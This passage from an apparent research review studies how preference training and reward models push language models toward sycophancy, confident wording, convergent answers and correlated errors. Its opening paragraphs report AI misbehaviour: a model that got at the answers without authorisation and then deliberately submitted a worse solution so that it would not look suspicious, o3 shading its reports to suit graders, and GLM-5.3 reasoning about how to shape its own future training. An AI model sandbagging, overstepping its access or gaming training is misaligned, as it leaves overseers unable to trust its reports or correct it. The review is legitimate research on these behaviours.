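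This is much closer to the economists' idea of an incentive. The later version of o3 behaves like Prendergast's worker, who changes their report after learning what the boss thinks. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model that even resembles reputational shading. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

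But the o3 results come from reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, and the grader in the documents was an automated code grader. The results do not show that human comparisons teach a model to anticipate what raters believe. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation, so conversation would be the natural place to look for the same effect.

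A model could also reason about its own training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally does this. It considers that developers might train on its outputs, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Højmark and Newman, who work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, noticed the reasoning in transcripts of standard evaluations that mentioned neither training nor future models.

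A forecaster with career concerns gives up some accuracy now for later rewards. GLM-5.3's reasoning also looks ahead, but to the model's future behaviour rather than its reputation. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared. They warn that a model with bad goals could use similar reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals. Their best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

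## What human raters and reward models reward

Preference training can magnify a small bias in the rewards, so it matters which answers the rewards favour. Raters' choices show whether people reward safe answers, as many of the economic models assume evaluators do. Reward models need to be measured separately, because training pushes a language model toward the answers they score highly, and those scores may exaggerate the raters' preferences or differ from them.

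### Familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. They write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

The first term is the answer's real usefulness and the last is noise. The middle term measures the answer's familiarity by its probability under a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If α is positive, raters choosing between two equally useful answers tend to prefer the more predictable one.

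The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. It is based on 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and on whether the more predictable answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This means that raters found the more predictable answer more helpful about 59% of the time when two answers differed in predictability by one standard deviation.

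Four more datasets showed the same tendency, though these comparisons did not control for correctness. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. The effect was smallest in a set of summaries judged by people. GPT-4 judged the answers in another of the four sets, so these results only partly reflect human preferences.

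In the ideal solution for preference training, this bias raises each of the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which favours answers that were already likely. The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula because it applies to an answer's average predictability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

It is also unclear how much of the bias concerns content. A base model's probabilities depend on wording as well as claims, so a surprising growth forecast in smooth prose could get a higher probability than a conventional one in clumsy prose. Predictable text may be clearer, in which case raters have a good reason to prefer it.

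The control for correctness could also hide part of the effect, because it relies on raters' judgements. Zhang and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people find text more truthful when it is easier to process. If raters marked a familiar falsehood as fully correct, the analysis would treat it as equal to a true answer and could miss the mistake we would expect from the economic models.

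Developers often use language models in place of human raters, and these models may not share the bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through successive stages of training. Each version judged 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but it hardly changed how much they preferred predictable stories as judges. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out an increase in that preference of up to 2.7 percentage points on an average pair.

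What counts as conventional also depends on the audience. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six automated judges, two of them reward models, on pairs of answers that expressed different values on topics from the World Values Survey. Without information about the user, the judges leaned toward secular answers, such as ones that gave little importance to God or national pride. Yet the largest group of survey respondents, 41%, combined traditional values with a concern for economic and physical security, so the judges were not favouring the most common view in the world. They would also reward the same slant for every reader, unlike Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers, which slant their reports toward their own readers.

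### Agreement with the user

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and a regression estimated how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the best predictors, and raters also rewarded truthfulness, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

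A second experiment used 266 misconceptions. For each one, raters chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that argued persuasively for the misconception. They could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

These raters had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no wish to see their own words confirmed. They must have shared the mistake, found the argument for it convincing or preferred its writing. The test was hard because the researchers had generated 4,096 agreeing answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

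The reward model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It usually scored the explained correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time. Much of its apparent preference for agreement may therefore have come from scoring fuller answers higher.

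Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that reward models still reward agreement with the user. They tested each of five reward models on questions where it already gave the right answer the highest score. They then added a suggestion from the user and checked whether the model now favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
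|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The oldest model agreed with wrong suggestions most often, but the AllenAI model is a clearer case of sycophancy. The oldest model agreed with right suggestions no more often than with wrong ones, although it had scored all those right answers highest before the user suggested them, so any suggestion seems to have disrupted its scoring. Even the best model in the table changed its ranking to match the user's mistake about a quarter of the time.

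*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) directly compared automated judges with people. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. One feature was flattery, which meant praising the user's question and agreeing with its premise.

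People chose the flattering answer about half the time, which suggests no overall preference for it. Four reward models chose it at a similar rate, but they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs. General-purpose language models used as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human raters with such a judge could therefore add a bias toward agreement that people didn't show.

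### Confident wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets, most of them containing human judgements, for expressions of certainty and doubt. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of preferred answers and 5.02% of rejected ones. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly more common in rejected answers. So the raters had a small bias against doubt but did not favour emphatic certainty.

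A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. When it scored short replies to questions about capital cities, plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and doubtful ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a plain reply with an average score would be preferred to a doubtful reply with an average score more than 99% of the time, whereas plain text had only a slight advantage in the human data. The comparison isn't exact, because doubt about a capital city may put raters off more than doubt in a long answer.

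A plain statement such as "Growth will be 2.5%" also sounds confident, even without the word "certainly". In another of their experiments, people had to decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. They relied on the answer about 90% of the time when its wording was plain or emphatic, but only about 10% of the time when it expressed doubt.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence scores. They made two copies of each answer and attached a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as the worse of a pair. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before it.

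Newer reward models still penalize expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues added the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five reward models they tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

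Some of the models could partly distinguish justified from unjustified confidence. Fein and colleagues had each model choose a low, medium or high confidence label for an answer. The correlation between the chosen label and the model's accuracy was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for the worst.

The evidence is less clear for questions of value. Ghate and colleagues name only GPT-4.1-Mini as preferring confident answers in their results, but they say in their discussion that five of the six judges leaned that way.

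### Why playing safe need not mean hedging

A model that plays safe may hedge because a warning protects it if its answer turns out to be wrong, but this protection matters only if the evaluator discovers mistakes.

Suppose a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Raters deduct only 0.1 from a hedged answer, even if it is wrong, but deduct 1 from an unhedged answer if they discover that it is wrong. If they discover a share d of mistakes, an unhedged answer loses 0.4d on average, so hedging scores higher on average only if they discover more than a quarter of mistakes. For an answer with a 90% chance of being right, hedging doesn't score higher on average even if they discover every mistake.

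A rater who can't check an answer may notice that it expresses doubt without being able to tell whether the doubt is warranted. The conditions that lead raters to favor conventional content can therefore also discourage verbal hedging. Raters may still welcome warnings in areas such as medical advice, where a confident mistake could be dangerous, but the tests above mostly used factual questions, school mathematics and general conversation.

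### Vague answers

An answer can avoid commitment without expressing any doubt. A model asked about the benefits of exercise might say that it "supports health, and enhances well-being", or that it reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The first answer is hard to prove wrong, but it tells the user little.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this kind of vagueness, mostly with questions about research on language processing. The reward models they tested chose the vague answer much more often than people did, and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. General-purpose models used as judges also favoured vagueness more than people did.

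Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to falsify, and that reward models then learn to score such statements higher. This resembles Camara and Dupuis's adviser, who avoids being tested by recommending inaction. But Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and people preferred vagueness much less when they saw it in isolation. A vague answer also tends to touch on more aspects of a question, so a reward model may wrongly score it as thorough.

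A reward model can learn such shortcuts from small imbalances in its training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54% of the time. Yet on pairs that differed mainly in jargon, the reward models favored a different answer from the human majority more than half the time. Across the five features tested, which also included length and the use of lists, a feature's strength had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

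These preferences can change from one generation of reward models to the next. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models preferred the wordier answer about 60% of the time. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, overcorrected. On school mathematics problems, these models were less likely to choose a correct answer over a wrong one if the correct answer was padded. The preference for vagueness may have changed too, since the reward models that showed it were trained on older data.

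### Grading that rewards guessing

Checking answers removes the incentive to match a rater's beliefs, but it can give a model another reason to sound sure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) considers graders that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, so admitting ignorance is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the right answer. The paper finds that the vast majority of popular evaluations grade this way.

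The incentive changes if wrong answers cost something. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. A model with a chance p of being right should then answer only if

$$p-\lambda(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ at 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With λ at 100, which the paper suggests for medical diagnosis, it should answer only when it is more than 99% sure. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets λ at zero, so the model should always answer.

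An experiment in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) supports the argument. Qwen3-8B rarely admitted ignorance, even on questions it got wrong. The researchers then trained it with a reward of 1 for either a correct answer or an expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Afterwards it declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 40.2%, from 22.3% on the questions it answered before the training.

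That reward is flawed because "I don't know" always earns 1, so a model that only maximized the reward would never answer. Qwen3-8B still answered some questions, and mostly declined those it would otherwise have got wrong. The result shows that how often a model says "I don't know" can depend heavily on how developers reward it.

Right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for following its evidence, so it doesn't give the model an incentive to shift its answer toward the conventional one. But if the model has no evidence beyond the common prior, its best guess is the conventional answer, and the grading gives it no reason to tell the user that this is a guess.

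### Which economic predictions fit

Preference-trained language models most closely resemble Prendergast's yes-man, because they can score higher by agreeing with the user. Reward models change their scores when given the user's opinion, even on questions whose answers they had ranked correctly. The evidence from human raters is weaker, since they reward truth as well as agreement and were roughly indifferent to flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test.

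Sharma and colleagues' measurements partly fit Brandenburger and Polak's model, in which evaluators reward what looks right before they know the outcome. Raters were more likely to choose a persuasive falsehood when the misconception was harder to recognise. But the experiment ranked difficulty by the plausibility Claude 2 assigned to each misconception, so it doesn't show whether raters were more likely to reward misconceptions they already believed.

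Ottaviani and Sørensen's prediction of shading remains largely untested at this stage of training. Typicality bias is consistent with it, but none of these studies tested whether raters would prefer a growth forecast of 2.5% to one of 3% when the evidence supported 3%. Ottaviani and Sørensen's model also predicts vagueness, but only when evaluators recognize shading and discount it. A fixed reward model can't do this, so its preference for vague answers must have another cause.

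The penalty for doubt partly resembles the incentive in models where people know their own ability and evaluators take boldness as a sign of talent. But forecasters in those models exaggerate the forecasts themselves, for example by moving from 4% to 5.5%. The rewards measured here favour confident wording, which an AI model can use just as easily for a forecast of 2.5%.

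## Whether preference training makes models' answers and errors more alike

Preference training can make a model's answers more alike even when raters don't favor conventional ones. If most raters prefer one answer, the model may end up giving it nearly every time, and copies of the model will then be right or wrong together. Most studies of the subject measure only this convergence, which doesn't show that the shared answer is a safe one.

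### Preference collapse

Suppose 51% of raters want a model to suggest coffee and 49% want it to suggest tea. A reward model that captured this split perfectly would score coffee slightly higher, and a language model trained only to maximise that score would always suggest coffee. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for cases where the trained model practically stops giving the answer a minority prefers.

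The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model softens the collapse but makes the result depend on the starting model's habits. For two answers, A and B, the ideal trained model gives A with probability

$$p_{\text{trained}}(A)=\frac{p_{\text{start}}(A)\,p_{\text{reward}}(A)}{p_{\text{start}}(A)\,p_{\text{reward}}(A)+p_{\text{start}}(B)\,p_{\text{reward}}(B)}$$

Here p_start is the starting model's probability of each answer, given that it produces one of the two. The other factor, p_reward, comes from the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores divided by β. When β is 1, p_reward equals the share of raters who prefer that answer. The table applies the formula to an answer that 70% of raters prefer.

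| Starting model gives A | Trained model gives A, β = 1 | Trained model gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 70% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The trained model matches the raters only in the middle row with β at 1. With β at 0.1, the answer that 30% of raters prefer almost disappears. More raters or a better reward model wouldn't restore it, because the calculation already assumes perfect scores. Typicality bias among raters could narrow the range of answers further.

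Xiao and colleagues looked for the effect in Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. For random pairs of answers, the starting model usually made one far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But each extra word lowers an answer's probability, so this imbalance may reflect differences in length more than a strong preference for one answer. They propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for less probable answers, so that an ideally trained model would match the raters' preferences exactly. A practical version reduced the mismatch between Llama-2-7B and its reward model by about 29%.

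Giving each answer as often as raters prefer it is a sensible goal for questions about drinks or political opinions, but not for questions of fact. If 70% of raters prefer the correct answer to a factual question, a model that gives that answer 99.9% of the time is better than one that gives it 70% of the time.

Collapse doesn't require human raters either. A model trained with automatic checking can still end up with only one way of being right. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports simulations with very simple models and β at 0.02, in which 99.6% of outputs were valid after training but barely varied.

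### Which stage of training removes variety

The training stage that removes the most variety differs between models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of open models, through three versions of its training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

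| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, probably because Think had little left. In its supervised stage, Think learned from the reasoning of two other models, while Instruct learned from a broader mixture. Instruct's supervised stage also started from the Think model and restored some of the variety that Think had lost, so the two versions are not fully independent. Language models had judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so its 23-point fall doesn't show the effect of training on human judgments alone.

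Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the decline in variety remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. Wording can also be a misleading measure of variety, because in some tasks the trained models used a wider vocabulary while their answers grew closer in meaning.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a similar difference between the training stages. They asked models for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, using 100 different phrasings. The digits the base models chose most often depended heavily on the phrasing. After supervised fine-tuning, the most common choices were nearly the same across phrasings, and they closely matched what the base model had already produced for one of them. DPO and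 the final stage mostly concentrated the answers further on the same choices. This convergence doesn't reflect caution, since no digit is a safer answer than another.

### A prediction market made of copies

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured whether preference training also makes errors more alike. In a prediction market, traders bet on possible outcomes and the price reflects their combined opinion. The market works best when traders make different mistakes, because these partly cancel out.

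The traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. They bet on TruthfulQA questions with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking turns in random order over three rounds. Each copy received the current price, then gave an answer and a confidence level. A program placed a bet if the confidence exceeded the price. Copies started with $100 and kept their winnings through a trial's 50 questions, so those that had been right could place larger bets.

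To compare the copies' errors, the researchers marked each answer 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, then calculated the correlation ρ between the marks of each pair of copies. With N copies, the effective number of independent forecasters is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Ten copies are equivalent to ten independent forecasters if ρ is 0 and to one if ρ is 1. In the market ρ was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding copies hardly helps, because this equivalent number approaches 1/ρ as N grows. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies all answered between 66% and 70% of questions correctly, no better than a single copy at 70%.

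Begin and colleagues then compared two publicly released models before and after DPO. One was Tulu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the other came from a group at Princeton.

| Model | ρ before DPO | ρ after DPO | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Princeton, 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

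The Princeton model's rise is the largest but the hardest to interpret, because the model was barely better than guessing before DPO, and guesses produce unrelated errors. The Tulu results are stronger evidence that DPO made errors more alike. Further training of the smaller Tulu model with verifiable rewards raised ρ only to 0.83, a change within the margin of error.

Begin and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in each answer. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, ρ was 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3, 0.65 at 0.7 and 0.54 at 1.0, while accuracy stayed between 69% and 71%. At 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21, but accuracy also dropped, to 62%. They conclude that temperature contributes to the similarity but isn't its main cause. Even at 1.0, ten copies counted as only 1.7 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.2 for models from different families.

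They tried three ways to make the traders' errors less alike:

- Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73%, compared with 70% without roles, a difference well within the margin of error.
- Running the copies at different temperatures lowered ρ to 0.45, but accuracy fell to 66%.
- Using different model families had the largest effect. The average correlation was 0.40 between families and 0.68 between copies of one model.

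None of these clearly made the market more accurate. Begin and colleagues also note that they tested only two-answer questions and no model larger than 70B, and that they haven't yet tested models trained by RLHF alone. TruthfulQA may inflate the correlations because the models could all have learned its misconceptions from their training text. The formula assumes that every pair of copies is equally correlated, and it describes errors, not market prices.

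### Why this is not copying or caution

For copies of one model that answer separately, ρ has a simple meaning. Let e be the chance that a copy gets a particular question wrong, and ē its average over all the questions. Then

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e)}{\bar e\,(1-\bar e)}$$

If every question has a 30% chance of a wrong answer, ρ is 0. If the model always gets the same 30% of questions wrong and the rest right, ρ is 1. Each copy is right 70% of the time in both cases. The correlation therefore measures how consistently the model repeats its own answers, and it can be high even if no copy has influenced another.

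Suppose a model leans toward the right answer on 70% of questions and toward the wrong one on the rest, and gives the answer it leans toward 89% of the time. Its ρ is 0.57 and its accuracy 66%. If training raises the 89% to 95% and changes nothing else, ρ becomes 0.78 and accuracy 68%. These figures are close to those for the smaller Tulu model before and after DPO, but the model in the example still leans toward the same answer on every question. By a similar calculation, giving the answers it already leaned toward more consistently could raise the larger Tulu model's accuracy to about 75% at most. It reached 78%, so DPO probably also made it lean toward the right answer on some questions where it had leaned toward the wrong one.

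Lowering the temperature also narrows a model's answers, without any training. Going from 1.0 to 0.3 raised ρ by 0.31, more than DPO did in either Tulu model. The two explanations therefore don't really conflict. A useful further test would be to sample the pre-DPO model at a lower temperature, to see whether DPO has any effect beyond ordinary narrowing.

Copying can't explain the rise after DPO, because the copies in those comparisons answered separately. Copies in the market could see the price, but this seems to have made little difference. Their correlations were about 0.60 to 0.70, compared with 0.59 to 0.65 for copies of the same model answering alone.

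The evidence that the shared answers are cautious is no better. One of Begin and colleagues' hypotheses is a pull toward a "shared safe prior", but they didn't measure whether the shared answers were safe. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are often popular misconceptions, so a general shift toward popular belief should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy rose after DPO in all three models. A model could still have moved toward a misconception on some questions. The traders weren't hedging either, since they typically stated 90% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right.

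Averaging the answers of many copies helps less after sharpening, partly because each copy is already more likely to give the majority's answer. In the example, a single copy after sharpening is right 68% of the time, close to the 70% that a majority vote among many copies would achieve before sharpening.

### Errors shared across laboratories

Models from different companies also make similar errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, three such models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters.

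The correlation of 0.77 overstates what the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so every model's error contains the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and several forecasters independently choose random probabilities with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.8. Spiro contrasts the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on different questions.

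Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, come closer to separating the two. They gave 15 open models 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate, and collected 2.5 million answers. Within any one question, the errors in a model's separate answers were essentially unrelated. Across questions, their correlation was 0.91, because a model's answers to each question varied around the same mistake. Averaging 30 answers therefore reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Between answers from different models, the correlation of errors across questions was 0.59.

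All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if their estimates were pulled toward about a million. Both shading and honest estimation from weak evidence can produce this pattern. It accounted for only about 17% of the error that a model's answers had in common. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it, different models' average errors on each question still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Shared training text or misleading questions could explain these correlations, while an audit suggested that mistakes in the answer key contributed little.

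Multiple-choice questions allow a different check, because two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

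None of these studies compares different laboratories' models before and after preference training, so they can't show how much of the similarity comes from shared pretraining text. Some evidence suggests that it matters. In Begin and colleagues' tests, copies of Llama 3.1 8B already had an error correlation of 0.36 before any fine-tuning. Samanta and colleagues found that one model family's base model could be used to predict the favourites another family settled on during supervised fine-tuning. Spiro found that the three models were most biased on much the same topics as human forecasters had been before ChatGPT existed, though with only five topics this could be chance. Most likely, pretraining supplies many of the shared answers and later training makes each model give them more consistently.

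Models from different laboratories still differ in useful ways. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, combined forecasts from 15 models on 94 questions that were resolved after all the models had finished training. The simple average had a Brier score of 0.313, where lower is better. A weighted combination, fitted to earlier questions, scored 0.241, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. This combination gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' than to models that were accurate on their own. But some of the improvement over the simple average may come from correcting overconfident forecasts.

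### Models that vary too much

Whether a model's answers are too alike depends on how much they ought to vary. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. If people divide evenly between two opinions, two people's answers match half the time. If a model gives one of those opinions 90% of the time, two of its answers match 82% of the time, a ratio of 1.64. A ratio below 1 means that the model's answers vary more than people's do.

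They tested four models that had already learned to follow instructions. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, they measured how similar two programs were. Both of Google's Gemma models were too uniform and both of Alibaba's Qwen models were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four.

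Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on real people's survey answers. After about 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey, although smaller amounts of data had first made one model much too uniform. The programming ratios also moved toward 1, whether they had started above or below it. A model's narrowness after earlier training is therefore not permanent, at least where developers have enough human answers for it to imitate. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) likewise brought a small model's political answers closer to the spread of public opinion, including on questions it hadn't trained on. But in a similar experiment with answers from a television quiz show, the model lost some of its creative ability.

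## Whether models follow a consensus they can see

To test whether a model copies other people's answers or merely gives similar ones, researchers have to vary whether it can see those answers and check whether its own answer changes. They also need to know how much evidence the other answers provide.

### A trading game

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, comes closest to meeting both conditions. Hansen and Lee had four language models play a trading game that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

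In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each can get a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, which is right 70% of the time. They also see the price and the earlier trades, but not the signals behind them.

Traders say in advance what they would do with each signal. If most earlier trades were purchases, a trader who would buy with either signal is herding, and one who would sell with either signal is a contrarian. Records of real trades don't show which traders are doing this, because they show only what each trader did with the evidence available, not what the trader would have done with a different signal.

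Whether herding is a mistake depends on the price. If the earlier trades imply a probability q that the asset is worth 100, a trader with a blue signal should value it at

$$100\times\frac{0.3q}{0.3q+0.7(1-q)}$$

and buy if the price is lower than that. Hansen and Lee ran the game with three pricing rules:

- When the price fully reflects earlier trades, it equals 100q, and herding never pays. After one purchase the price is 70. The asset is then worth 50 to a trader with a blue signal and 84 to one with a white signal, so each should follow their own signal.
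- When the price responds too slowly, herding sometimes pays. The computer that sets the price treats most trades as random, but the traders know that nearly all of them reflect someone's signal.
- When the price stays at 50, herding pays once purchases outnumber sales by two, or the reverse. After two purchases, the asset is worth 70 even to a trader with a blue signal.

A trader who learns rationally from others should therefore herd under the last two rules but not the first. The table gives the four models' averages. The figures for people come from the original experiment, which did not use a fixed price.

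| Price response | Herding would have paid (models) | Models herded | People herded | Models followed their signal | People followed their signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0% | 0% | 5% | 61% | 46% |
| Too slow | 37% | 0% | 6% | 97% | 51% |
| None | 38% | 0% | not tested | over 99% | not tested |

The models never herded, but people seldom did either. The larger difference is that people often refused to trade whatever their signal.

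The models avoided herding by neglecting the other trades, which was a mistake. In a 2026 presentation of the paper, Hansen and Lee describe a round where four purchases and one sale had raised the price only to 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, as if nobody had traded. The correct values were 96 and 83, so its plan to sell on a blue signal would have lost about 21 on average. The same mistake explains why 9% of the models' decisions were contrarian when the price responded fully. Once the price passes 70, a trader who considers only their own signal will sell with either one.

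The models did herd when the prompt told them, round by round, that following the herd was optimal. With the slow price, they herded in 47% of decisions, although herding would have been profitable in 82%. When told only to act as professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits, they still never herded with the slow price.

All four models are now old, and the result depended on how the experimenters labelled the signals. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, Llama 3 herded in 88% of its decisions at the fixed price.

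### Analysts' ratings

In the trading game, models have to infer what others know from what they did. A stock analyst's report states the analyst's rating outright, usually in the first sentence. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) gave 19 models 8,868 of these reports and asked them to rate each company themselves as bullish, neutral or bearish. Each report had three versions, one with the analyst's rating, one without the sentence stating it, and one with a false rating in its place.

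Their herding score is the share of the N reports on which the model's rating, m, matches the analyst's or the false one, a:

$$\text{herding score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[m_i=a_i]$$

The table gives the scores for seven of the models, and how often their ratings agreed with the stock's later return.

| Model | Matched analyst, rating hidden | Matched analyst, rating shown | Matched false rating | Accuracy, rating hidden | Accuracy, rating shown |
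|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 95% | 34% | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 96% | 49% | 33.9% | 33.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80% | 91% | 36% | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 98% | 37% | 34.2% | 33.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 96% | 60% | 34.1% | 33.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 84% | 95% | 49% | 27.5% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 88% | 98% | 11% | 26.7% | 32.9% |

GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87% of the time without seeing the rating, presumably because the rest of the report supports it, so a high score doesn't prove that a model copied the rating. Showing the rating added about 7 points for GPT-5, and between 6 and 21 points across all the models.

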